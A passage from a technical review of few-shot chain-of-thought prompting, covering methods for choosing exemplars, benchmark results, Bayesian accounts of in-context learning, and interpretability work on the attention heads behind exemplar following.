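Zhang and colleagues' own method, Auto-CoT, is designed to choose diverse exemplars. It groups the questions by their embeddings into clusters, usually eight, and selects the question nearest the centre of each. GPT-3 then writes a solution to each selected question. If the question is longer than 60 tokens or the solution has more than five steps, Auto-CoT tries the next nearest question.

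Clustering is useful because the errors are concentrated. GPT-3 got 52.3% of the questions wrong in one of the eight clusters. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly reason that if all the wrong solutions fell into one cluster, the chance of getting eight correct exemplars would be above 87.5%. Seven exemplars would certainly be correct, but the eighth, drawn at random from the bad cluster, would be correct only about 48% of the time. The limits on length may improve those odds.

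With GPT-3, Auto-CoT matched or beat the hand-written exemplars on all ten benchmarks, often by a point or less. With Codex, it scored higher on GSM8K (62.8% against 59.4%) but lower on MultiArith (93.2% against 96.8%). Auto-CoT's accuracy on MultiArith hardly fell even when half of its exemplars were wrong. Wrong exemplars from the same cluster as the question lowered accuracy more, which makes sense if unrelated mistakes give a model nothing consistent to copy.

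*Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) found that clustering on GSM8K mostly picked problems with three or four steps and passed over the hard ones.

### Balancing similarity and variety

Maximal marginal relevance is a compromise that Ye and colleagues borrowed from document search. It picks exemplars one at a time and gives each remaining candidate the score

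λ · (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) · (greatest similarity to those already chosen)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and there are three candidates. A has a similarity of 0.90 to the question, B has 0.88 and C has 0.60. The set is still empty, so A goes first. B's similarity to A is 0.95 and C's is 0.20, which gives

B: 0.5 · 0.88 − 0.5 · 0.95 = −0.035

C: 0.5 · 0.60 − 0.5 · 0.20 = 0.20

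The method chooses C next, although B is much closer to the question. It would choose B only if λ were above about 0.73. In the potato case, A and B might be two chef problems with the same mistake, and C would at least add something different.

On GSM8K with Codex, random exemplars gave 64.6%, the most similar ones (λ = 1) gave 66.7%, and λ = 0.5 gave 68.2%. Setting λ = 0, which ignores similarity to the question, gave 63.5%. The scores at λ = 0.5 are identical to those in the paper's main comparison. If Ye and colleagues chose λ from this sweep, the 1.5-point gain over plain similarity is slightly overstated.

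Ye and colleagues wanted a set of exemplars with complementary reasoning. That is hard to measure, so they used dissimilarity between questions as a proxy. The proxy can fail in both directions, since two problems about potatoes may need different methods, and a problem about potatoes may need the same method as one about washing cars.

They did mix strategies deliberately in a smaller experiment. Some exemplars used only addition and others used only multiplication. The test questions needed both, such as finding the total cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The scores are percentages, averaged over four sets of exemplars.

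| Model | Addition only | Multiplication only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (original) | 13.5 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| text-davinci-001 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 52.0 |

The mixed sets scored highest every time, but beat the better unmixed set by less than 2 points. When its exemplars used only addition, text-davinci-002 still solved half of the questions that needed both addition and multiplication. A model that could only repeat the operations in its exemplars would have failed nearly all of them.

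### Longer solutions

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, used the eight training problems whose solutions had the most steps, counting each line as a step. On GSM8K, these solutions averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 in the usual hand-written set and 2.8 in a random one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Hand-written | Random | Most steps |
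|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, GSM8K | 48.1 | 49.7 | 55.4 |
| GPT-3, MultiArith | 90.8 | 89.5 | 94.2 |
| GPT-3, MathQA | 30.1 | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| Codex, GSM8K | 61.0 | 60.4 | 66.6 |
| Codex, MultiArith | 95.8 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Codex, MathQA | 29.3 | 40.5 | 47.3 |

The largest gain, 18 points for Codex on MathQA, is relative to hand-written exemplars that didn't come from MathQA. Using randomly chosen MathQA problems as exemplars was enough to gain 11 of those points.

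Exemplars with more steps also make the whole prompt longer. Fu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of step count and prompt length on 200 validation questions from GSM8K. Accuracy was 58.5% with eight exemplars of nine steps each, but 51.0% with 24 exemplars of three steps each, which have the same total number of steps. They concluded that the number of steps per exemplar matters most. But accuracy was also only 51.0% with eight nine-step exemplars whose steps were about half as long. The amount of explanation in each step seems to matter as much as the number of steps.

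Codex wrote longer solutions after longer exemplars, so it copied at least their length. It is unclear whether this hurt its performance on short problems, because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, longer exemplars gave the clearest gains on problems with few steps, but according to a caption, short exemplars did better on GSM8K problems of up to three steps.

Choosing exemplars by similarity scored 69.5% on MathQA, compared with 42.5% for choosing them by length. Many MathQA questions differ from a training problem only in details such as the numbers, so the user wants the model to copy the nearest exemplar's strategy. On competition problems, as described earlier, similarly worded exemplars made reasoning models perform worse.

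### Questions the model is unsure about

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, spent human effort where the model was least sure of itself. In their method, Active-Prompt, the model answers each of up to 1,000 training questions ten times. If h of its k answers are different, the uncertainty is

u = h / k

One way to choose exemplars is to have the model answer each question several times and measure its uncertainty as the number of different answers divided by the total. Ten answers with four different values score 0.4, while ten identical answers score 0.1. A person then writes solutions to the most uncertain questions, and these become the exemplars for every test question. Asking the model how confident it was didn't work, because it was usually overconfident.

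With text-davinci-002, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 67.9% with the usual hand-written exemplars, 71.8% with new exemplars for random questions, and 74.9% with new exemplars for questions the model was uncertain about. All three figures include a majority vote. Writing new exemplars therefore accounted for more than half of the 7-point gain, and choosing uncertain questions accounted for about 3 points. With Codex, choosing uncertain questions instead of random ones added 1.5 points.

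Who wrote the solutions could matter more than the rule for choosing questions. On joining the last letters of four words, accuracy in the main experiment was 67.7% with the uncertain questions and 65.5% with the random ones. In a check with two different annotators, accuracy with the uncertain questions was only 58.3% and 57.5%.

This rule is the most likely to teach a model a strategy it lacks. But it also puts the same unusual problems before questions that the model could already solve in its own way, and Diao and colleagues don't report whether the model did worse on those questions.

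### Exemplars the model writes itself

In analogical prompting, the model writes its own exemplars. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, told it to recall three to five relevant but distinct problems, solve them, and then solve the actual question, all in one output. On MATH, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 33.9% with a plain request to reason, 34.9% with five fixed exemplars and 37.3% with exemplars it wrote itself. On GSM8K, the weaker text-davinci-001 scored 11% with similar exemplars from the training data and 9% with its own, while the stronger text-davinci-003 scored 57% with exemplars from the training data and 61% with its own.

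A model that writes its own exemplars can recall the wrong strategy, as happened with one programming problem. The program had to find a point in a list of ones and twos where the product of the numbers before it equals the product of those after it. When models went straight to writing related problems, they tended to write about palindromes, which look similar but need another method. When they first wrote a short tutorial on the core idea, their exemplars were about running products, the method the problem required. On a set of such programming problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's first attempt was right 11% of the time with ordinary exemplars, 13% with exemplars it wrote itself and 15% when it also wrote the tutorial.

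Yasunaga and colleagues also read 50 wrong answers to mathematics problems. In 22 cases the model's exemplars were irrelevant or wrong, and in 12 they were sound but didn't carry over to the new problem, for instance because it was harder. In 8 cases the model had relied too heavily on particular exemplars. This last figure is one of the few direct counts in this literature of anything like strategy copying, though nobody reran the 8 questions without the exemplars. Irrelevant or wrong exemplars also preceded 15 of 50 right answers.

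Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked in *Relevant or Random* whether exemplars have to be relevant. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write random problems instead of relevant ones, including biology questions such as how photosynthesis works.

| Exemplars the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | Five logic and language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the question | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Random, same type of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
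| Random, biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

The mathematics results probably arose because relevant problems are harder, so the model solves fewer of them. In samples of 50 exemplars for MATH, 62% of the relevant ones had correct solutions, compared with 86% of the random mathematics problems. Qin and colleagues then replaced the solutions with GPT-4's, which were mostly correct. With these solutions, accuracy on MATH was 44.4% for relevant exemplars and 40.0% for random ones, while on GSM8K the two were almost equal.

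Qin and colleagues conclude that correctness is the key factor, but their MATH result suggests that relevance also matters once the solutions are right. Auto-CoT's experiments showed the same pattern. A model tends to follow the strategy of a similar exemplar, and whether this helps depends on the correctness of the exemplar's solution.

Qin and colleagues didn't test a prompt that simply asks the model to reason, without exemplars. Yasunaga and colleagues got 75.8% on GSM8K from GPT-3.5 Turbo with such a prompt, which is higher than Qin and colleagues' 71.5%. The exemplars may therefore not have helped at all, but the two groups may have used different versions of the model.

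### Number and order

Yasunaga and colleagues found that a model scored 34.8% on MATH when it wrote one exemplar for itself, 36.7% when it wrote two, and about 37% when it wrote three to five. They think the score was lower with one exemplar because the model relied too heavily on it. That is plausible, but the scores would look the same if one exemplar simply held less useful information.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, varied the number of exemplars on GSM8K, using human-written solutions. Each cell gives the percentage with similar exemplars, then with random ones.

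| Exemplars | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 / 32.5 | 67.8 / 69.3 | 35.3 / 35.9 |
| 2 | 33.6 / 32.5 | 69.0 / 73.6 | 36.2 / 38.1 |
| 4 | 33.5 / 34.0 | 71.7 / 73.1 | 38.1 / 39.7 |
| 6 | 34.7 / 34.0 | 68.8 / 71.7 | 36.6 / 37.3 |

Going from one exemplar to four helped all three models, but the two newer ones did worse with six. Random exemplars beat similar ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons, even though humans wrote the solutions. This goes against the older results with GPT-3.

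The order of exemplars seems to affect accuracy less than the choice of exemplars. Ye and colleagues tried five random orders for each GSM8K question with Codex. Average accuracy was 65.4% with random exemplars, 68.6% with exemplars chosen by similarity, and 69.4% with exemplars chosen by maximal marginal relevance, while the variance between orders was only about 1. An average over orders can't show whether a model is more likely to use the last exemplar's strategy. Testing that would require exemplars with different strategies, each placed last in turn.

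### Equal accuracy on different questions

Yan and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on all 1,319 GSM8K questions 45 times, each time with a different random exemplar. The average score was 67.7%, and the best and worst exemplars were only 4.0 points apart. Yet the model got 146 questions right every time and 52 wrong every time, while its results on the other 85% varied between runs.

That figure overstates how erratic the model was, because a single failure in 45 attempts is enough for a question to count. The model answered another 347 questions correctly more than 90% of the time. Even a trivial change to a prompt can change whether an answer is right, so some of the variation may have nothing to do with the content of the exemplars.

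Some of the failures do come from copying an exemplar's content rather than its strategy. In one question, Mary has 6 jars of sprinkles, each jar decorates 8 cupcakes, and a pan holds 12 cupcakes. After an exemplar about the price of a bicycle, the model correctly found that she needs 4 pans. After an exemplar about jars that each hold 160 coins, it copied the 160, calculated that Mary had 6 × 160 = 960 sprinkles, and answered 10 pans.

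Yan and colleagues sorted 180 failures on questions that the model usually got right. Only 17 (9%) contained information taken from the exemplar. The rest were 41 calculation errors, 57 errors in the reasoning steps and 65 cases of repeated output. However, the researchers estimate from the model's attention patterns that exemplars caused about 60% of the failures. Their categories don't include one for failures where the model borrowed the exemplar's strategy.

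### Strategies that the model can carry out

In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) chose strategies by what they call executability, which is how well a particular model does with a strategy. Their prompts contain short hints, such as a suggestion to introduce coordinates, rather than worked exemplars, so the results are only indirect evidence about few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

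They collected 4,895 competition problems, each with a human and a model-written solution, and had a model extract a few strategies from each solution. To score a strategy on a training problem, they gave it to the target model as a hint and ran the model three times. If c runs succeed, the score is

(1 + c) / (2 + 3)

Two successes give a score of 0.6. The added 1 and 2 keep the score from being exactly 0 or 1 after so few runs. A small trained predictor then estimates the scores for a new problem, and the prompt includes up to five of the most promising hints. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B in percent, averaged over five runs. Apex is a set of extremely hard competition problems.

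| Added to the prompt | Liang and colleagues' test problems | AIME 2025 | Apex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4 | 70.7 | 11.0 |
| One similar worked exemplar | 67.6 | 70.3 | 11.4 |
| Hints from human solutions | 69.4 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| Hints from model solutions | 68.2 | 72.0 | 12.7 |
| Hints chosen by executability | 70.2 | 74.7 | 14.7 |

The worked exemplar made almost no difference, and adding more exemplars sometimes made results worse. Hints chosen by executability did best, although their 4-point gain on AIME is little more than one question out of 30. A method that explores several partial solutions did slightly better than these hints on AIME and Apex but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

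The score measures how often the model succeeds with a hint, not how much the hint raises its success rate, so any hint will score well on an easy problem.

Human solutions relied more on added lines and symmetry, while model solutions relied more on coordinates and algebra. How often a strategy appeared in correct solutions was a poor guide to how well it worked as a hint. On Liang and colleagues' measure, the gap between the two was smaller for GPT-5.1 (0.17) than for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model (0.24). An exemplar may therefore do harm if the model can't carry out its strategy, even when the strategy fits the question. The definition of harmful copying used so far doesn't cover this case, because it assumes correct execution.

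### What remains of the older rankings

The rankings from 2022 to 2024 are mostly out of date for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues retested choosing the exemplars most similar to the question, choosing those with the most reasoning steps, maximal marginal relevance, two other rules that favour variety (Vote-k and DPP), and EXPLORA, which evaluates whole sets of exemplars. On strong models, none of these methods reliably beat using no exemplars. The retest did not include Auto-CoT, Active-Prompt or analogical prompting.

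An earlier ranking reappeared in 2026. When Liang and colleagues chose hints by similarity, maximal marginal relevance beat plain embedding similarity on AIME with all three models, by 0.7 to 1.3 points, or less than half a question. With Qwen3-14B, maximal marginal relevance reached 71.0%, practically the same as using no hints.

Gains of this size are hard to trust when the baseline is only one or a few random sets. If the scores of Yan and colleagues' 45 exemplars follow a bell curve, their range of 4.0 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.9. Two exemplars picked at random would then differ by more than 2.5 points about one time in twenty. A fair test would compare a selection rule with the spread of scores from many random sets.

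Tuning can produce gains nearly as large as those from choosing exemplars. In Fu and colleagues' validation runs, changing "Q:" to "Question:" added 4 points, while choosing long solutions added 5.5. They rightly used separate validation questions for this. When researchers instead use the test questions to choose the wording, the number of exemplars or λ, part of the reported gain comes from picking the setting that happened to score best on those questions.

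Accuracy also doesn't show which strategy the model used. Of these studies, only the one by Liang and colleagues checked this, using GPT-5.1 to judge whether solutions carried out the hinted strategies. Correct solutions did so more often than incorrect ones. But a sound strategy carried out correctly is likely to produce a correct solution anyway, and the model might have chosen the same strategy without the hint. Running the same check on solutions written without hints would show how often that happens.

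## Theories of why models follow exemplars, and measurements inside models

The most developed theory of why models follow exemplars treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, with each exemplar making some continuations more plausible than others. The theory predicts numerically how far a few exemplars should shift a model away from its default strategy. Other researchers have looked inside models for the parts that do the copying, often by switching parts off and seeing what fails. Most of this work used small models and exemplars without reasoning, so it applies only loosely to few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

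### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, observe that most of the documents models train on keep to one subject and one form. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that recognises a biography can predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call the hidden factor that governs a document its concept. When a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, the model infers the concept the exemplars share and continues with "Polish".

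Let h stand for a hypothesis about the prompt, with x, D and y for the question, exemplars and answer as before. The model's prediction is then an average over hypotheses:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_h p(y | x, h) · p(h | x, D)

The exemplars affect only the last factor, the probability of each hypothesis given the prompt. The account is called Bayesian after Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence.

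Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become as accurate as possible with enough exemplars, provided that the training text comes from a particular kind of random process and includes the concept the exemplars share. Each exemplar must also reveal more about that concept than the abrupt transitions between exemplars obscure. These transitions are unlike ordinary text, since a biography wouldn't normally go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Longer exemplars help because they provide more evidence per transition. If that carries over to real prompts, an exemplar that includes reasoning should influence the model more than one that gives only the answer.

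Xie and colleagues then trained small models on artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the exemplars, as predicted. In-context learning failed when the prompts used concepts that were missing from the training text. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few exemplars than with none, then recovered as more were added. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar layout of a prompt causes the initial drop.

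### A worked case

The hypothesis a model infers from its exemplars can include a strategy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* uses the same kind of formula and includes the solution format and the handling of distracting facts in what the model infers.

In the earlier example, Ana has 12 stickers after her brother gave her 5. One strategy is to pick the operation that fits the story, which gives 7. The other is to add whatever numbers appear, which gives 17. Suppose the odds based on the question alone are 95 to 5 in favour of the right strategy, and every exemplar is an addition problem.

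Both strategies solve the exemplars correctly, but they don't predict them equally well. If stories that call for addition, subtraction and multiplication are equally common, the right strategy leads one to expect an addition problem a third of the time. The add-everything strategy leads one to expect it every time. Each exemplar therefore favours adding by a factor of 3, and after n exemplars the odds on the right strategy are

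19 / 3ⁿ

The table gives the probability of the right strategy, first for these starting odds and then for a model that starts at 999 to 1.

| Addition exemplars | Starting at 95 to 5 | Starting at 999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 86% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 68% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 41% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 19% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 13.2% |

With three exemplars, the second model loses only 2.5 percentage points, so an experimenter with a few dozen questions would probably conclude that it ignores them, but would see otherwise with eight. Prior knowledge protects a model, but starting odds about fifty times as strong only move the tipping point from the third exemplar to the seventh.

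A single subtraction exemplar would rule out the strategy of adding all the numbers, which can't produce a subtraction step, so an experimenter can use a mixed set of exemplars as a control.

The calculation assumes that the model already knows both strategies, that every exemplar counts equally regardless of position, and that the model uses each strategy in proportion to its probability. A model that always used the more probable strategy would switch from always answering 7 after two exemplars to always answering 17 after three.

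### Fitting the account to real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a looser version to real models. Let N be the number of exemplars. The log-odds that the model behaves as the exemplars do are

b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, negative if the model is reluctant, and γ is the strength of the evidence. If α is 0, every exemplar counts equally, as in the sticker case. If α is larger, later exemplars add less. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) works with the same kind of curve and gives its tipping point as

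N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the sticker figures, N* is 2.7 when α is 0, so the add-everything strategy would take over at the third exemplar. When α is 0.5, N* rises to 7.2 and the strategy would take over at the eighth.

Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 bare exemplars. One task was to label sentences from financial news after the researchers had swapped the labels' meanings. The main tasks were yes-or-no questions, which the exemplars answered in a consistent character. In these tasks, the model's behaviour changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Across them, the formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

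They also calculated the average difference between the model's internal states on two contrasting sets of prompts, then added that difference to its states while it read a new prompt. This shifted the whole curve toward fewer or more exemplars, as changing b would. Something inside the model therefore acts like starting odds, and researchers can alter it without changing the exemplars.

A close fit doesn't prove that the model applies Bayes' rule, because many mechanisms with a threshold produce an S-shaped curve. If the exemplars are independent pieces of evidence, any α above 0 departs from ideal Bayesian updating. *AutoElicit* (2024) also cites evidence that language models fail a test any Bayesian learner should pass when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner samples exemplars from its own predictions and adds them to the prompt, its later predictions should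 stay the same on average.

Exemplar order is also a problem for the simple version, because multiplying factors gives the same result in any order. In the artificial-text experiments of Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four exemplars changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* reports order effects in real models, though the direction differs between models. With 28 of 32 sentiment exemplars negated, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when the negated ones were nearest the question and 70.1% when they came first. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B did better with the negated ones nearest the question.

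*Belief or Circuitry?* adds the proposal that the more complex a hypothesis is, the lower its starting odds. This would fit the hindsight neglect test, since judging a bet by whether the player won is simpler than calculating its expected value.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Xie and colleagues propose that a model uses exemplars to select among things it already knows. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition and contrast it with task learning, in which the model learns a new rule from the exemplars. They separated the two by changing the labels on bare exemplars in 16 classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

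| Labels in the exemplars | Example | What can produce a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A good review, "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | A good review, "negative" or "positive" by chance | Recognition only |
| Abstract | A good review, "1" | Mostly learning |

Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model that beats chance with them must be relying on what it already knew. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight randomly labeled exemplars. Larger models and more exemplars brought little improvement. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved steadily with more exemplars. With 16 exemplars, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta did as well with abstract labels as with correct labels.

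The distinction matters for strategy copying because recognition can only lead a model to strategies it already has, while learning could give it one it has never used, including a wrong one. But the boundary is less firm than the experiment suggests, because, as Pan and colleagues point out, a model might map "1" back to "positive" and then proceed as usual, which would be an advanced form of recognition. They also tested only classification tasks, on models that are now old.

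In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked two abilities through pre-training. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task from the examples, and task learning is picking up a new task from them. They found that the two abilities compete, and that stronger competition was correlated with worse in-context learning.

### Parts of a model that continue patterns

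Some attention heads specialise in repetition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied these "induction heads" in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If the current token is A, an induction head attends to the token B that followed an earlier A and makes B more likely to come next. A head in an earlier layer makes this possible by giving each token information about the one before it.

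An induction head could easily help a model reproduce "The answer is" at the end of each solution. Copying a strategy would take a looser match, in which the current text and its continuation only resemble those in the exemplar. For example, after an exemplar that turns "has 4 marbles and finds 3" into 4 + 3, a loose match might lead the model to write 12 + 5 for a problem about Ana's stickers.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads and their looser variants may account for most in-context learning. They describe their evidence as causal for small models, where removing the heads sharply reduced in-context learning, and mainly correlational for large models. For example, the heads in large models appear at the same point in training as a jump in in-context learning.

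*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar intervention on newer models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance when their induction heads were disabled. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

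Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, got a different result with ordinary language tasks. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, using ten bare exemplars per prompt. The output of a function-vector head acts as a compact summary of the task. Inserting that summary into a prompt whose exemplars have shuffled answers makes the model more likely to answer correctly.

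Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy far more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Some heads are both types, so they also tested removing induction heads while leaving the strongest function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads matter for that measure, but it differs from accuracy after a few exemplars. A function vector looks more like the hypothesis h in the Bayesian account than like word-by-word copying, since it represents the whole task and works without the exemplars that produced it. Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the heads that create function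 vectors begin training as induction heads and change later, so pattern copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism.

### Inside models given worked exemplars

Few studies have intervened on a model while it follows a worked exemplar. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, ran Qwen2.5 0.5B on 32 simple word problems, once after a worked exemplar and once after one without reasoning. They recorded the outputs of selected attention heads while the model wrote its reasoning in the first run, and inserted them into the second just after the words "The answer is".

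Transferring the output of one attention head at a time had no useful effect. Transferring the outputs of about a dozen together moved the model's predictions towards those it made after reasoning, while transferring random values did not. However, the reasoning often contains the answer, so the transfer may simply have carried the answer over. Dura and colleagues partly addressed this by transferring outputs from a different problem, which still had an effect, though a weaker one.

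They also disabled the selected heads while the model reasoned, and the number of problems it solved fell from 21 of 32 to none. With random heads disabled, it solved 12. Heads chosen for their response to random values also mattered, since disabling them left 4 or 9 problems solved, depending on the selection rule. The model wrote many tokens with the heads disabled, so small disturbances could also have built up.

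In some of the printed failures, the model lost the closing phrase, garbled numbers or mixed content from the exemplar into its answer. Following an exemplar well apparently depends on keeping it separate from the question, and the same heads seem to support both abilities. Every exemplar used the same type of operation as its question, so the experiment can't show how a model copies an unsuitable strategy.

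Other measurements are correlational. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave six models four worked exemplars and compared the words in the models' reasoning with those in the exemplars and the question. Words for actions and for the order of steps matched the exemplars more often, while numbers in arithmetic tasks mostly matched the question. On GSM8K, prompts that led models to follow the exemplars' step structure more closely also gave higher accuracy, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.92.

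*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* takes this as a sign that structure matters more than correct logic. But the prompts included exemplars for other tasks, such as judging sentences about sport. Arithmetic exemplars suit GSM8K in both structure and method, so the correlation can't separate their effects. The attention analyses by Cheng and colleagues and by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh are also correlational, because they measure what a model attends to without changing that attention.

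### Exemplars against prior knowledge

In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang and colleagues compared what models take from exemplars with what they learned in training. They gave Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models GSM8K questions under three conditions: with suitable worked exemplars, with worked exemplars for other tasks, and with only a request to think step by step. They then counted different types of word in the models' reasoning.

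Even when the exemplars in these runs were about sport or coin flips, the models did arithmetic, with plenty of numbers and operators. They did copy the exemplars' style, using connecting words such as "so" and "therefore" more often and verbs less often than without exemplars. We would expect them to copy style but keep their own strategy if the question strongly favours arithmetic and a coin-flip method doesn't apply to it.

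The study's false exemplars described earlier did little harm in sets of four or five, but sets of 40 halved accuracy on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues conclude that models rely mostly on prior knowledge at first, then mostly on the exemplars as they accumulate. The Bayesian account can reproduce this pattern. If a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of the right strategy and each false exemplar divides those odds by 1.2, the right strategy has a probability of 99.8% after five exemplars and 40% after 40. But this is only weak support for the account, because two freely chosen numbers can reproduce many patterns.

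The type of error also mattered. On the coin task, false reasoning with right answers did very little harm, while consistently reversed answers did more. On GSM8K, the false answers were random numbers, which follow no rule the model could pick up, and accuracy fell more gradually.

For one example, Yang and colleagues also recorded the probability the model gave each token it chose. The probabilities were steady after correct exemplars and fluctuated after false ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model detected the errors. Unfamiliar text could cause the same fluctuation, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

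Yang and colleagues also replaced short exemplars with long ones written by reasoning models. On a set of competition problems, the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 32B then wrote an average of 1,305 tokens instead of 415, and its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 63.8%. They saw the models imitate the reflection on earlier steps in the exemplars, which Cheng and colleagues had not seen in the same model family. Longer exemplars didn't always improve accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B went from 77.0% to 82.5% with one set of long exemplars, but to 62.0% with another, even longer set.

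### Right answers from wrong rules

The Bayesian account doesn't require that a model can state the hypothesis it acts on, and *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that models often can't. The study tested 16 models on nine datasets that require working out a rule from bare exemplars and applying it to a new case. The rules transform grids, number lists or sentences in made-up languages. On average, models scored about 30% when they answered directly and 25% when they reasoned first, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. On two datasets where the number of exemplars could vary, the gap widened as exemplars were added.

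Written reasoning may lower accuracy by putting distance between the exemplars and the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models write irrelevant text before answering, using Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown to the number 1. Accuracy generally fell as this text grew longer, so distance does some harm. But on two of the datasets, models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. When the researchers removed the stated answer from the reasoning and moved the rest in front of the exemplars, accuracy rose but stayed below that of direct answers. Some of the harm therefore comes from the content of the reasoning.

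They then tested models separately on inferring the rule and on applying the correct rule when given it. Inferring was harder on both datasets. In one of them, MiniSCAN, nonsense words stand for other words or for operations such as repeating a word three times. Models succeeded at both stages in only 5.3% of MiniSCAN cases, but they gave the right answer 16.7% of the time when they reasoned in the ordinary way.

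If models infer the same rules in both situations, they reached about two-thirds of their right answers without succeeding at both stages. That assumption may not hold, because the tests of the two stages used separate prompts. The pattern also did not appear on the other dataset, List Function, where success at both stages closely matched ordinary accuracy.

In one published example from List Function, Llama 3.1 405B stated the wrong rule but gave the correct answer in the same response. The correct rule was to keep everything after the first 0, and the new list was 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93. The model wrote that the rule was to pick out numbers smaller than the one before them, with special treatment for 0. The program it wrote for that rule would return 89, 21, 53, 40, but it answered 53, 40, 93.

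Here the exemplars affected the answer directly instead of through the reasoning, so the model followed a pattern that it didn't write down. A researcher who sorts traces by strategy would assign this response to the wrong rule. Strategy copying could be missed in the same way, since a trace might describe a suitable method while the answer follows the exemplars. Chua and colleagues found something similar in GPT-3.5, whose traces never mentioned the misleading patterns that had affected them.

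Zheng and colleagues go further and argue that when a model writes the wrong rule but still answers correctly, implicit pattern-following produces the answer. Among correct answers, cases where the model inferred the wrong rule but could also answer correctly without reasoning were 3.6 times as common as the reverse on MiniSCAN and 7.5 times as common on List Function. This evidence is only correlational, because a model that can answer a question directly might still have reached that answer another way when it reasoned.

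The result is also limited to the study's setting, which had no worked exemplars. Such exemplars might have shown the models how to find a rule. Among the reasoning models tested, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three datasets, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5%), while o1-mini averaged 18.7%. All of these models are now old.

### How the theories compare with the evidence

The table sets the main theories against findings from this section and earlier ones.

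| Finding | Weighing hypotheses | Recognising the task | Continuing patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five false exemplars do little harm, 40 halve accuracy | Fits, with strong starting odds | Doesn't fit, since more exemplars hardly help recognition | Fits, since the pattern repeats more often |
| Off-topic solutions don't hurt Flan-PaLM on arithmetic | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| A model carries the number 160 from an exemplar into a new problem | Needs an extra assumption | Doesn't fit | Fits |
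| Reordering exemplars changes accuracy | Doesn't fit the simple version | No prediction | No clear prediction |
| Large models pick up arbitrary labels | Fits if the rule is among the hypotheses | Doesn't fit without task learning | Fits the looser version |

No single theory explains everything, and the theories may describe different levels of the same process. Attention heads that continue patterns could supply the wording, while something like a function vector encodes the strategy.

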